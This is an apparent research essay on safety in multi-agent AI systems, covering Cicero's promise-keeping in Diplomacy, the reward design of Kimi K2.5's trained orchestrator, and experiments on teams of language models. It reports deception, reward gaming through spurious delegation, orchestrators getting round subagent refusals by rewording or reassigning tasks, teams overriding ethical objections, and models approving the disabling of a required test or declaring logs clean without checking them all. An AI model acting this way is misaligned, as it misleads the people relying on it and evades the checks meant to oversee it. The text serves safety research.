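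Meta and its critics are largely assessing different properties. One is honesty per message, meaning that each message matches the current plan. Cicero's messages did so to a considerable degree, at least for its orders in the current turn. The other is honesty of the player, meaning that people who rely on its messages aren't misled about what it will do, or hear in time that the plan has changed. Nothing in Cicero's design ensured this. Markus Zijlstra, who worked on Cicero, gives a similar account in Dharna, Lu and colleagues' *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of researchers' firsthand accounts. He recalls that the messages were in line with the plans, but that Cicero still learned to exploit features of the communication phase.

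### Counting broken promises

Selected examples can't show how often Cicero misled people. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) organised 24 new games, each with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the remaining places. This time, the players knew they were facing an AI. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games.

The researchers used a program to find messages in which a player promised a move, and compared the promises with the orders that followed:

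| Who wrote to whom | Messages with a broken promise |
|---|---|
| Cicero to humans | 0.76% |
| Humans to Cicero | 1.2% |
| Humans to humans | 1.5% |

The count includes promises that a player broke after an innocent change of plan, so it doesn't depend on Meta's view that changes of mind are excusable. Even so, Cicero broke its word to humans about half as often as they broke theirs to each other. This is good evidence against Park and colleagues' description of it as an expert liar. But only about half of the messages the program flagged contained a broken promise, and it missed nearly 30 per cent of the real cases. It also couldn't detect a player who agreed to an alliance without naming a move, or a deception that developed over a long conversation. The North Sea case depends on a sequence of messages to two players, which such a count can miss.

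Players marked 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from humans. These suspicions are poor evidence of lying, however, because players recognised only five of the 45 lies that other humans admitted telling them.

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins more through strategy than through talk. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, the most useful type of message added an average of 0.2 supply centres, and the true effect could easily have been zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in the USC Information Sciences Institute's *Deception, Persuasion and AI* that Cicero's messages are "not reflective of what it's actually doing". That claim is hard to reconcile with the low rate of broken promises in his study. But if talk added little to Cicero's score, the planner had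 little to gain from deception, and a planner that gained more might deceive people more often.

Meta could have made Cicero keep more of its promises by raising the weight from 0.003. In the Channel example, a weight of 0.008 would prevent the attack. But the same term also keeps Cicero close to ordinary human tactics, so a higher weight would probably make it a weaker player. A separate penalty for breaking a promise, or a rule that Cicero must send a correction before it changes its orders, would be more precise. Either would need software that recognises promises reliably, which Wongkamjan and colleagues' results show is difficult.

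Another approach is to make agreements binding. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, published the same month as Meta's paper, gives Diplomacy programs a simple protocol for negotiating joint plans as contracts. A binding contract restricts which moves an agent can make, so it still holds if a planner later finds a better option. Ordinary Diplomacy and most conversations outside the game have no such contracts.

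### Later planners and writers

Much of the later work does without Cicero's division of labour. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any general language model play the full game without a separate planner. It also mentions two successors to Cicero: Richelieu, which improves by playing against itself, and DipLLM, which needs only a little extra training.

Models that both plan and negotiate don't always do both well. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1, a strong planner at the time, controlled much less territory when it also had to negotiate. Another language model labelled 1,864 messages and judged that more than 98 per cent of each model's messages matched its stated objectives. This again measures the honesty of individual messages, and the evidence is weaker than in Cicero's case. Cicero's intents directly determine its moves unless the plan changes, so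 researchers can record them and compare them with its messages. A general model's stated objective is only more text, and may differ from whatever leads it to choose a move.

*Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's planner to help the person receiving the messages. It uses Cicero's estimates of what moves are worth to flag proposals that are probably deceptive, so that players can reconsider before they submit their orders. For comparison, the researchers asked a small language model to judge the messages directly. The model flagged nearly half of them as deceptive, which would be little help to a player with a few minutes to decide whom to trust.

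## Kimi K2.5: a trained orchestrator over frozen subagents

Meta's engineers decided how Cicero's planner would use its language model, but the outer agent in Kimi K2.5 learned by trial and error how to use its modules. K2.5 is a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026 and that anyone can download. In a mode called Agent Swarm, it acts as an orchestrator and splits a job among subagents, which are also language models. Moonshot trained the orchestrator to get better results from the subagents but did not change the subagents' weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. K2.5 therefore shows what can happen to a module's safety when only the agent around it learns.

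### Sixty grants

The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes an orchestrator that can search the web, browse pages and run code. It also has one tool that creates a subagent with a name and written instructions, and another that gives a subagent a task. The subagent then works with its own memory and returns a single message.

As an illustration, suppose a village library wants to know the closing dates of 60 grants:

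1. The orchestrator takes one step to find a list of the grants.
2. It takes another step to create six subagents and ask each for the closing dates of ten grants.
3. Five subagents need 20 steps each, and the sixth needs 24. Each returns a list of dates.
4. The orchestrator takes one last step to combine the lists into a table.

In the Kimi Team's own, larger example, a user supplied 24 hours of somebody playing a computer game, split across 32 videos, and asked for a web page with a timeline. The orchestrator created a subagent for each video, read the files the subagents produced, and created nine more subagents to cut short clips. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* describes a similar job where 100 subagents look for the top three creators in 100 niche areas of YouTube.

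### Why the subagents are frozen

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times and receives a numerical score, called a reward, for each attempt. Training then adjusts the system's weights to make actions that led to higher scores more likely.

Moonshot trained only the orchestrator, since training the subagents with it would make it hard to assign credit. Suppose the library's table has 58 correct dates and two that the fourth subagent invented. The table scores well overall, so training would reward the fourth subagent along with the others. If the orchestrator had instead combined the lists incorrectly, training would penalise six subagents that had done nothing wrong.

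Joint training can also be unstable. The orchestrator learns which requests work, but if the subagents are being trained too, the same request may later produce a different result.

Moonshot therefore used fixed copies of the model from an intermediate stage of training. It started with small subagents, to save computing power, and later moved to larger ones. The orchestrator's training treats a subagent's message as an observation, like a web page from a search. The reward changes how the orchestrator requests and uses these messages, but not how the subagents write them. All these reasons concern efficient training, and the Kimi Team doesn't present freezing as a safety measure.

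### Paying for teamwork, then stopping

The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

r = r_perf + λ1 · r_parallel + λ2 · r_finish

The main term, r_perf, measures how well the system did the job. The term r_parallel rewards creating subagents, to prevent "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator does everything itself because it hasn't yet learned to delegate well. But this bonus encourages "spurious parallelism", where the orchestrator creates many subagents without dividing the work sensibly. The term r_finish counters this by rewarding subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights λ1 and λ2 determine how much the two bonuses count.

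Moonshot lowers both weights to zero during training, so that in the end only the result of the job counts. An example with invented numbers shows why this is necessary. Suppose that both weights are 0.2 early in training, and that the orchestrator is still clumsy at delegating:

| What the orchestrator does | r_perf | r_parallel | r_finish | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
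| Works alone and creates subagents that finish nothing | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Divides the job sensibly | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Works alone and gives subagents trivial tasks | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The bonuses make sensible delegation score higher than working alone, so the orchestrator gets some practice at it. But handing out trivial tasks just to appear to delegate scores even higher, because those tasks are easy to finish. Once the bonus weights reach zero, this pretence earns nothing extra. If practice has by then raised r_perf for sensible delegation to 0.7, sensible delegation becomes the best choice. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of such training methods, likewise describes the bonuses as temporary scaffolding and notes that Moonshot hasn't disclosed how quickly the weights fall.

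Moonshot also limits the time a job may take, using a measure called critical steps:

critical steps = Σ (S_main + max S_sub)

The sum runs over the stages of the job. For each stage, S_main is the number of steps the orchestrator takes, and max S_sub is the number the slowest subagent takes. The library's job has 1 + (1 + 24) + 1 = 27 critical steps, while an agent doing the same work alone would need about 126.

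This measure rewards speed but doesn't limit total work. Suppose the orchestrator created 60 subagents with one grant each, and each needed four steps because it had to start from scratch. The subagents would take 240 steps instead of 124, but the critical steps would fall from 27 to 7. Yudkowsky wanted a task-based agent to use limited effort. Each subagent here uses very little, but the system as a whole has a reason to use more when that makes it faster.

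### Speed, accuracy and later versions

According to Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, the swarm can have up to 100 subagents and take up to 1,500 coordinated steps. On WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts from the web, the Kimi Team found that the swarm reached a given accuracy 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, with a larger advantage at higher accuracies. In the announcement, Moonshot also reports an 80 per cent cut in running time in internal tests, which would make the swarm five times as fast.

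The swarm was more accurate too:

| Test | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test of very large jobs | 41.6% | 58.3% |

A single agent can run out of room for its notes. When K2.5 could discard old ones, it scored 74.9 per cent alone on BrowseComp, and the swarm's gain falls to only 3.5 percentage points against that score. Moonshot designed the third test to favour jobs that divide well, so a large gain there is unsurprising.

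*SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for orchestrators, found that K2.5 ran more subagents at once than any other model tested, but saved no more time this way than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The early bonus for creating subagents may have left K2.5 with a habit that lowering the reward weights didn't remove, although the benchmark doesn't test this.

Moonshot has since enlarged the swarm. *Kimi K2.6*, Moonshot AI's announcement of its April 2026 release, gives limits of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. K2.6 scored 86.3 per cent on BrowseComp with the swarm and 83.2 per cent without it. Kimi K3 followed in July (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*). Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* page lists the same limits for the K3 swarm as for K2.6 and names the same training method. In October, Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, which Franzen (2026) describes in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open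 weights leadership* as K3 with further training.

### What freezing preserves

A language model's weights and input together determine the probability of each possible output. If the weights stay fixed, training the orchestrator doesn't change the model's distribution of outputs for a given input, which is P(y | x) in the notation used earlier for a module inside a maximiser. The output can still differ between calls with the same input, because the model samples at random from that distribution.

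Freezing the subagents makes safety testing easier. Suppose testers find that a subagent invents a closing date in 1 per cent of cases when asked to find the date and leave a blank if it can't. Training the orchestrator can't change that figure. If Moonshot had trained the subagents too, testers would have had to measure it again after every round of training.

However, the guarantee holds only for the same input, which includes the subagent's instructions, its tools and whatever it finds on the web. The finished product must also use the weights that the testers examined, and Moonshot changed to larger subagents during training. Freezing was Moonshot's choice for its own training, and anyone who downloads the model can train the subagents further.

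A fixed limit on steps is also useful because it bounds the work of the orchestrator and each subagent, whatever the orchestrator has learned. In the BrowseComp test, Moonshot allowed the orchestrator at most 15 steps and each subagent at most 100. But an orchestrator can continue unfinished work by giving it to a new subagent.

### What training can still change

The orchestrator chooses the inputs, and training can move it towards requests that the testers never tried or tried only rarely. Suppose the subagent invents a date in 1 per cent of cases when it may leave a blank, but in 20 per cent when the request is to "give a date for every grant". If the testers used the stricter wording in only one request out of a hundred, they would have measured an average rate of

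0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 1.2%.

Now suppose the reward counts correct dates and doesn't penalise wrong ones. Guessing can then only raise the reward, so training makes the stricter wording more common. If the orchestrator comes to use it half the time, the subagents invent dates in about 10.5 per cent of cases, although their weights haven't changed. This is input selection, and it doesn't require the orchestrator to intend deception.

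The orchestrator also writes the subagents' instructions, which define each subagent's "role, capabilities, and boundaries", according to Moonshot's description of the tool. Freezing a subagent's weights preserves only the limits that training has built into them. If a subagent is safe only because its instructions tell it to stay within a narrow job, the orchestrator can remove that limit by writing different instructions.

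Refusals cause a related problem. If Moonshot counts a refused subtask as unfinished, r_finish rewards the orchestrator for wording its requests so that subagents don't refuse. This incentive remains after λ2 reaches zero, as long as the job scores better with the subtask completed. The Kimi Team doesn't explain how refusals affect the reward, so the strength of this effect is unknown.

K2.6 could make refusals even easier to get around. Moonshot describes a preview feature called Claw Groups, in which K2.6 coordinates agents that may run on other models and belong to different people. When an agent fails or stalls, K2.6 can give its task to another. This is sensible if the agent has crashed, but if K2.6 treats a justified refusal as a failure, it could bypass the refusal by reassigning the task.

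The orchestrator can also combine outputs in ways that nobody tested. In one of Moonshot's demonstrations, K2.6 read a person's CV, used 100 subagents to match it with 100 jobs in California, and produced 100 customised CVs. That use is harmless, but if a safety rule allowed each subagent to contact only one stranger, every subagent could obey the rule while the swarm sent 100 unwanted messages. Each subagent sees only its own part of the job, so it may have no way to notice the total.

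The Kimi Team's report contains no safety test of the whole swarm or of an individual subagent. The report includes CyberGym, a benchmark that measures ability, on which K2.5 found 41.3 per cent of a set of known software flaws. Greater ability to find flaws is a reason to do more safety testing. The K2.6 announcement claims "enhanced safety awareness" in long research tasks but gives no figures. Testers could usefully record the requests that the orchestrator sends at the end of its training and measure how the frozen subagents respond. They would also have to judge the finished job, since testing each response separately would miss the hundred unwanted messages.

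### Is the orchestrator a maximiser?

The trained orchestrator has a policy that gives each possible next action a probability, and it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Unlike a utility maximiser, it isn't designed to calculate the expected utility of its options. Moonshot's software calculates the orchestrator's reward during training, and nothing needs to calculate it when a customer uses the product.

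But training pushes the policy towards what a maximiser of the reward would do. Moonshot has the model make several attempts at each problem, then adjusts the probability of the actions in each attempt according to

r − r̄,

where r is the attempt's reward and r̄ is the average for that problem. If the average is 0.6, an attempt that scored 0.9 becomes more likely and one that scored 0.3 becomes less likely. If this process worked perfectly, it would produce the policy with the highest expected reward on the training tasks. Spurious parallelism is evidence that the pressure is real, because it raises the reward without helping with the job, and the Kimi Team added r_finish to prevent it.

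Serial collapse, however, suggests that the orchestrator is not an ideal maximiser. The Kimi Team calls it a local optimum, meaning that small changes in behaviour lower the score even though a larger change would raise it. An ideal maximiser would compare working alone with skilled delegation and choose delegation, but the orchestrator needed a temporary bonus to discover that strategy. A policy like this can therefore miss very high-scoring strategies, including harmful ones, if they are very different from anything it has tried.

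Moonshot's training method also penalises large changes to the policy in each round. This is weaker protection than a quantiliser's cap, because the penalty applies to the change from the latest policy instead of from a trusted original. If the probability of some request could rise by at most 20 per cent per round, it could still rise by a factor of 1.2^50, or about 9,100, over 50 rounds. That would take it from one in a million to almost one in a hundred.

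The reward for a job also depends only on that job, which has a limited number of steps. The published formula includes no reward for gaining resources for later jobs or staying switched on afterwards. The orchestrator began as a general language model trained on human writing and trained to follow instructions, so it might decline an action that would raise its score, much as Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank for money. But training on many jobs could also give it a general tendency to pursue goals that continues outside the training tasks, making it the kind of accidental optimiser that worries Demski and Garrabrant. The published results don't settle whether this happened.

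On this evidence, the orchestrator looks more like a task-based agent that has learned to score well than an agent with an open-ended goal. That makes some dangers from the earlier examples less likely, such as a factory agent removing a subagent's off switch to protect future production. The evidence is less reassuring about input selection, which can happen even if the orchestrator never compares expected utilities.

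### Claude Code and Codex

Other companies sell systems in which one agent directs several more. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has a lead agent that hands out subtasks and combines the results. It comes with subagents for exploring code and planning, and users can define their own. OpenAI's Codex manages several programming agents that work in parallel. Zhang found that, as of 4 May 2026, neither company had disclosed whether it uses reinforcement learning to train the coordination itself. Moonshot's system was the clearest public example of such training.

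This matters to anyone who wants to rely on tests of a subagent. If people write the delegation rules and nobody trains the lead agent on the results, its requests to subagents should change mainly when people change the rules or the model. If the companies do train coordination, the requests can drift towards whatever scores well, as in the library example. In either case, a ready-made subagent is easier to test because testers know its standing instructions in advance, though the lead agent still chooses its tasks.

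These systems can also do far more than any one subagent. Zhang cites an Anthropic project in which sixteen copies of Claude, working in parallel on a compiler, wrote about 100,000 lines of code over roughly 2,000 sessions. Anthropic has warned that subagents make it harder for users to understand and redirect a job in progress.

Zhang's survey of 84 works found no reinforcement learning method designed specifically to teach an orchestrator when to stop, and none that trains a system to remain easy for people to redirect during a job. For now, the people who run the system have to set a limit such as Moonshot's 15 steps, because the published reward doesn't train the orchestrator to favor one.

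## Experiments on orchestrated teams of language models

Moonshot published no safety test of its swarm, but other researchers have measured how language models behave in teams. Several ran the same model alone and in a team, the most direct way to test whether its safety carries over. Teams often did worse than single models, though they did better in some medical tests. The size of the difference varied greatly between models and tasks.

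### Who speaks first

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, argue that the safety of a team of agents depends on which of them see each other's answers, in what order, and how the system combines those answers. They tested this on 5,760 invented loan applications, covering every combination of a set of names, ages, visa types, incomes, credit scores and loan sizes. Four copies of a model assessed each application as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. In one arrangement, the copies answered in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last one decided. In the other, the copies answered separately, and another copy acted as judge.

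When the agents answered in turn, the result depended heavily on the order. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, approved 36 per cent of the applications in one order and 95 per cent in another, with the same agents, instructions and applications. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B approved between 72 and 93 per cent. Approval rates were generally lowest when the risk manager went first.

The second failure is a cascade, in which later agents adopt an early judgement whether or not it is correct. The large models agreed more than 99.9 per cent of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1 per cent of errors, while the small model agreed about 90 per cent of the time and corrected about 20 per cent. Some of the large models were probably following whichever went first, because what they agreed on changed with their order. Agreement alone would be weak evidence of copying, since four copies of one model might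 agree even if they worked separately.

The third failure is meeting a fairness target by abandoning the task. A common fairness measure compares approval rates between groups of people, so a system that approves everybody gets a perfect score but is no use to a lender. When the small model's copies answered separately, the judge approved 98 per cent of all applications, including 95 per cent of those with low credit scores. Llama 70B avoided this failure, approving 75 per cent of applicants with low scores and 90 per cent of those with high ones.

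The paper's results contradict the claim in its full title that safety does not depend on model scale. The effect of order shrank from 59 percentage points in the small model to about 21 in the large ones, and the third failure appeared only in the small model. The main text gives the small model's lowest approval rate as 67 per cent, but the appendix gives 36. The text also names four models, while the appendix reports three. All the models date from 2024. The effect of order is still large enough that a bank using such a system should test more than one order.

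### A hidden coordinator

*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) describes 365 runs with teams of five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some teams had a leader known to all the agents, some had a hidden orchestrator whose edited summaries reached the other agents as updates to "team policy", and the rest had no leader. About half the teams also received long ethical instructions. In 180 runs, the agents lived in an imaginary housing facility that made increasingly abusive demands and finally told them to choose someone to send out into the freezing cold. In the other 185, they reviewed a software specification.

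Fukui's main measure for the housing scenario is a "dissociation index". Agents could speak publicly or write private notes, and the index is

z(private share) + z(protective words) − z(sexual words).

The private share is the proportion of a team's actions that were private notes. The other two terms are keyword counts, and z is the number of standard deviations above the average for all runs. Among teams with the ethical instructions, the index averaged 0.65 with a hidden orchestrator and −0.34 with a visible leader, a difference of about one standard deviation.

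The index measures how often agents used certain words and chose one channel over another, not a mental state, despite its name. Protective words were slightly rarer with a hidden orchestrator, which would lower the index, so the increase must come mainly from private notes. Hidden orchestrators wrote privately in 44 per cent of their actions, compared with 22 per cent for visible leaders. But Fukui had told the hidden orchestrators that the others couldn't directly see what they said, which gave them less reason to speak publicly. The workers under hidden orchestrators also wrote more private notes than agents in leaderless teams, 11 per cent compared with 6. What Fukui told the orchestrators can't explain this, so the hidden editing may have had some effect on the workers.

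The specification contained a contradiction, a security hole and a privacy setting that users would struggle to find. All 125 teams that reviewed it found at least one of these faults, and at least 98 per cent of teams found each fault. The task was too easy for Sonnet 4.5, so the results could not show any difference between the teams. The scoring was also generous because it was based on keywords. All 60 teams that reviewed a clean specification also produced keyword matches, about half as many on average.

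These results don't establish Fukui's conclusion that tests of output can miss dangerous distortions inside a team, though it may be true. Private notes are another kind of output, and nothing in the experiment links a larger number of them to harm. The index and the detection rates also come from different tasks, as Fukui acknowledges. A more convincing test would use a review hard enough for teams to fail, and check whether teams that write more private notes also miss more faults. Llama 3.3 70B often failed the review in small pilot rounds, but each round had only eight or nine runs and there are no matching figures for the model alone, so we can't tell how much the team contributed to the failures.

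### Trusting the label

An orchestrator also has to decide which subagent to believe. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that orchestrators often give weight to a subagent's apparent model family, even when the evidence points the other way. The study covers 1,890 tasks and 27,826 valid runs, with eight orchestrator models in up to three software frameworks. Each orchestrator had four subagents, one with instructions that made its advice risky and three that served the user. The researchers varied the labels that showed the orchestrator what kind of model each subagent was.

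The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's answer in 26 per cent of tasks when the family labels were correct and in 75 per cent when they were reversed. Reversing the labels had less effect on the system's final actions, raising the share of tasks in which the risky answer determined the action from 18 to 25 per cent.

When another subagent contradicted the risky advice, the orchestrator still acted on it in 72 per cent of cases, on average across the systems. But the risky subagent kept control after a contradiction in only 760 runs, less than 3 per cent of the total. The orchestrator received no contradicting evidence in 73 per cent of tasks when it could choose how many subagents to consult, and in 49 per cent even when it consulted all four.

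When the orchestrator consulted all four subagents and one recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available in 84 per cent of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25 per cent. Three well-behaved subagents couldn't make the whole system safe, because their warnings had an effect only if the orchestrator accepted them. This resembles bypass, except that the orchestrator seems to have misjudged the warnings rather than found them a hindrance.

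A language model scored these runs, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of experts on a sample of 96. A more serious weakness is that the models behind the subagents change along with the label in the examples Mao and colleagues give, so the label may not explain the whole difference. When Mao and colleagues hid the labels from one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3, most of their measures improved, but actual harm at the end of the task rose slightly in two of the three frameworks.

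### The same model alone and in a team

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same twelve tasks to single models and to teams of copies. Ten were consultancy jobs, such as raising a regional bank's profits, and two were programming jobs. They ran each consultancy job 15 times and each programming job 50 times, and scored the results from 0 to 1 for business value and for ethics.

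With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' consultancy proposals scored 0.55 higher on business value and 0.48 lower on ethics than those of single models. Single models refused more often, but refusals explain only about a fifth of the ethics gap. A language model scored the proposals, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 proposals. The human ratings showed the same pattern, with an average ethics score of 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for single models.

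The agents' messages suggest how this happened. Those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed their part without considering ethics. Some agents with broader roles objected, but their colleagues ignored the objections and stopped emailing the agents who raised them. This is a clear case of bypass, because the objecting agents kept to their principles and the team carried on without them.

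With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared in the consultancy jobs and in one of the two programming jobs, but stayed the same size in the other. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone. Shen and colleagues designed every task so that business and ethics would conflict, so their results show that a model can behave less ethically in a team than alone, but not how often this would happen in ordinary work.

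In a follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams*, some of the same researchers looked for the cause (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). They compared a single programmer with a team in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. They tested five Claude models, running each combination of model and team about 30 times on each of two programming tasks.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was required to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so the program had to exceed its budget or miss at least half the cases.

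Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap. Its teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the programs it wrote alone. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for the other two models. But on the second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing its teams only on the recommender would not have revealed the large gap on the sepsis task.

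Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others who could also deal with it. The teams were less likely to test the complete program on patient data, notice that it missed cases and try to fix it. When the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the average gap on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4. The same behaviours explained the recommender results much less well. The language model that labelled the behaviours had access to the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its labels.

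The attempted remedies provide better evidence because they changed the teams directly. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and had the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. This brought most teams close to the single model's level, although Opus 4.6 teams still fell 8 points short on the recommender. The study covers only Claude models, so it's unclear how well the remedy would work for others.

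Dividing the work is a form of input selection, even if the manager has no wish to hide anything. A programmer who is told only to "write the function that reads patient records" has little chance to notice that the finished program will send sick people home. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a model for operating computers always refused when used alone but almost never refused once a larger system had split the job into subtasks. The model had also refused harmless requests, so its refusals were not much of a safety property, but they did depend on its seeing the whole job.

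Even the software that turns a single model into an agent can change the model's behaviour. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared models alone with the same models inside scientific agents. One of these agents, DrugAgent, raised the success rate of harmful requests by 70 percentage points. It also lowered the model's accuracy on a difficult science test by 34 points, so it may have disrupted the model's behaviour in general, not only its safety.

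### Weak readers and group pressure

A careful orchestrator can also become less safe by relying on a less careful subagent. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, asked orchestrators to answer 180 questions from files that included false records. In one test in Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 accepted the false version once when it read the files itself, 75 times when it had to rely on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and never when it relied on another copy of Opus 5. The weaker model's reading, rather than delegation itself, therefore caused most of the errors.

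Haiku accepted the false version 136 times when it worked alone, so in this test the system was somewhat safer than its weakest agent, despite the paper's title. In other tests the two were about equally safe. Wang and Mannby used invented facts and forced the orchestrator to delegate, and repeating a measurement changed the result 13 per cent of the time. An orchestrator that checked the original record made almost no errors, so this check may be a simple precaution for important questions.

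Teammates can also influence a model by pressing it to agree. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) scored 25,960 runs by 19 models. Each model did a task alone, with cooperative teammates, and with a teammate scripted to cause trouble. The leading models resisted pressure to do something unsafe in at least 93 per cent of tests.

Some models were more likely to agree to a request when more teammates supported it. When one teammate asked Claude Opus 5.5 to approve switching off a required software test, it agreed in 22 per cent of runs. When four or more supported the request, it agreed in 43 to 48 per cent. It agreed in only 8 per cent when the other fifteen teammates were neutral, so the increase came from pressure, not the size of the group. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon never agreed.

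Team size did matter when a model had to inspect its teammates' logs, one of which had entries deleted to hide a forbidden change. With one or four teammates, Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 never declared all the logs clean after checking only some and missing the deletion. With sixteen, they did so in 74 per cent of runs, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol checked all sixteen logs every time. This is a reason for caution about relying on an orchestrator to check 100 subagents. Wu and colleagues scripted the troublesome teammates, so their figures don't measure how often real agents would behave like that.

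### Teams that did better

Some teams of language models are safer than their members, at least in medicine. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), councils of models were 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate than individual models at answering questions about eye disease. Omissions caused the harm in 60 per cent of the councils' harmful answers, compared with 45 per cent of the individual models' harmful answers. The harm from the councils' answers also seemed less severe, but only 48 of those answers were harmful, so this difference could be due to chance.

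*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark for medical advice, found that combining three leading models didn't always reduce harm. It worked better when a strong model did the final review and when the models came from different companies. Models from different companies probably make different mistakes, as Drexler hoped independent services would.

Every member of a medical council can consider the whole question, while each programmer in the sepsis team had only one piece of the program. This may explain why the first kind of team catches mistakes and the second overlooks them, though no experiment here tested it directly. Seeing the whole question isn't enough, since the loan agents all saw the full application and the large models still seem to have followed whichever agent spoke first. A second opinion is therefore most useful when the agent giving it hasn't yet read the first.

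### Which teams had an outer agent with a goal

Four of the studies clearly include an outer agent that directs others towards a goal:

| Study | Outer agent | Its assigned goal |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | A project manager in the programming jobs | Build software that serves the business |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | A project manager | Meet a safety target and a business target |
| Mao and colleagues | An orchestrator with four subagents | Complete the user's task |
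| Wang and Mannby | An orchestrator that delegates its reading | Answer a question correctly |

The larger system in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* also divides up a user's job. The loan agents, the medical councils and the teammates that Wu and colleagues studied show group effects, such as copying, pressure and pooled answers. Fukui's hidden orchestrator belongs with them because its special role was to edit and pass on messages at fixed points, not to choose what work the others did.

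Shen and colleagues came closest to varying the outer agent's goal. In some runs, they told the agents to ignore ethics. Single copies of Opus 4.1 often refused, while teams produced proposals that were even more profitable and less ethical. In the sepsis task, single agents still wouldn't discharge patients in ways that endangered their lives, but teams were more willing to. However, the researchers changed the workers' instructions as well as the managers', so these runs can't separate the effect of the outer agent's goal from the effect of less scrupulous workers. A cleaner experiment would keep the subagents the same and change only the orchestrator's goal.

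These outer agents are language models following instructions, not utility maximisers, and most of the failures came from carelessness, misplaced trust or a poor division of work. An orchestrator that searched for the best way to use its subagents for its own goal could exploit the same weaknesses deliberately, and these experiments don't estimate how much more harm that would do.
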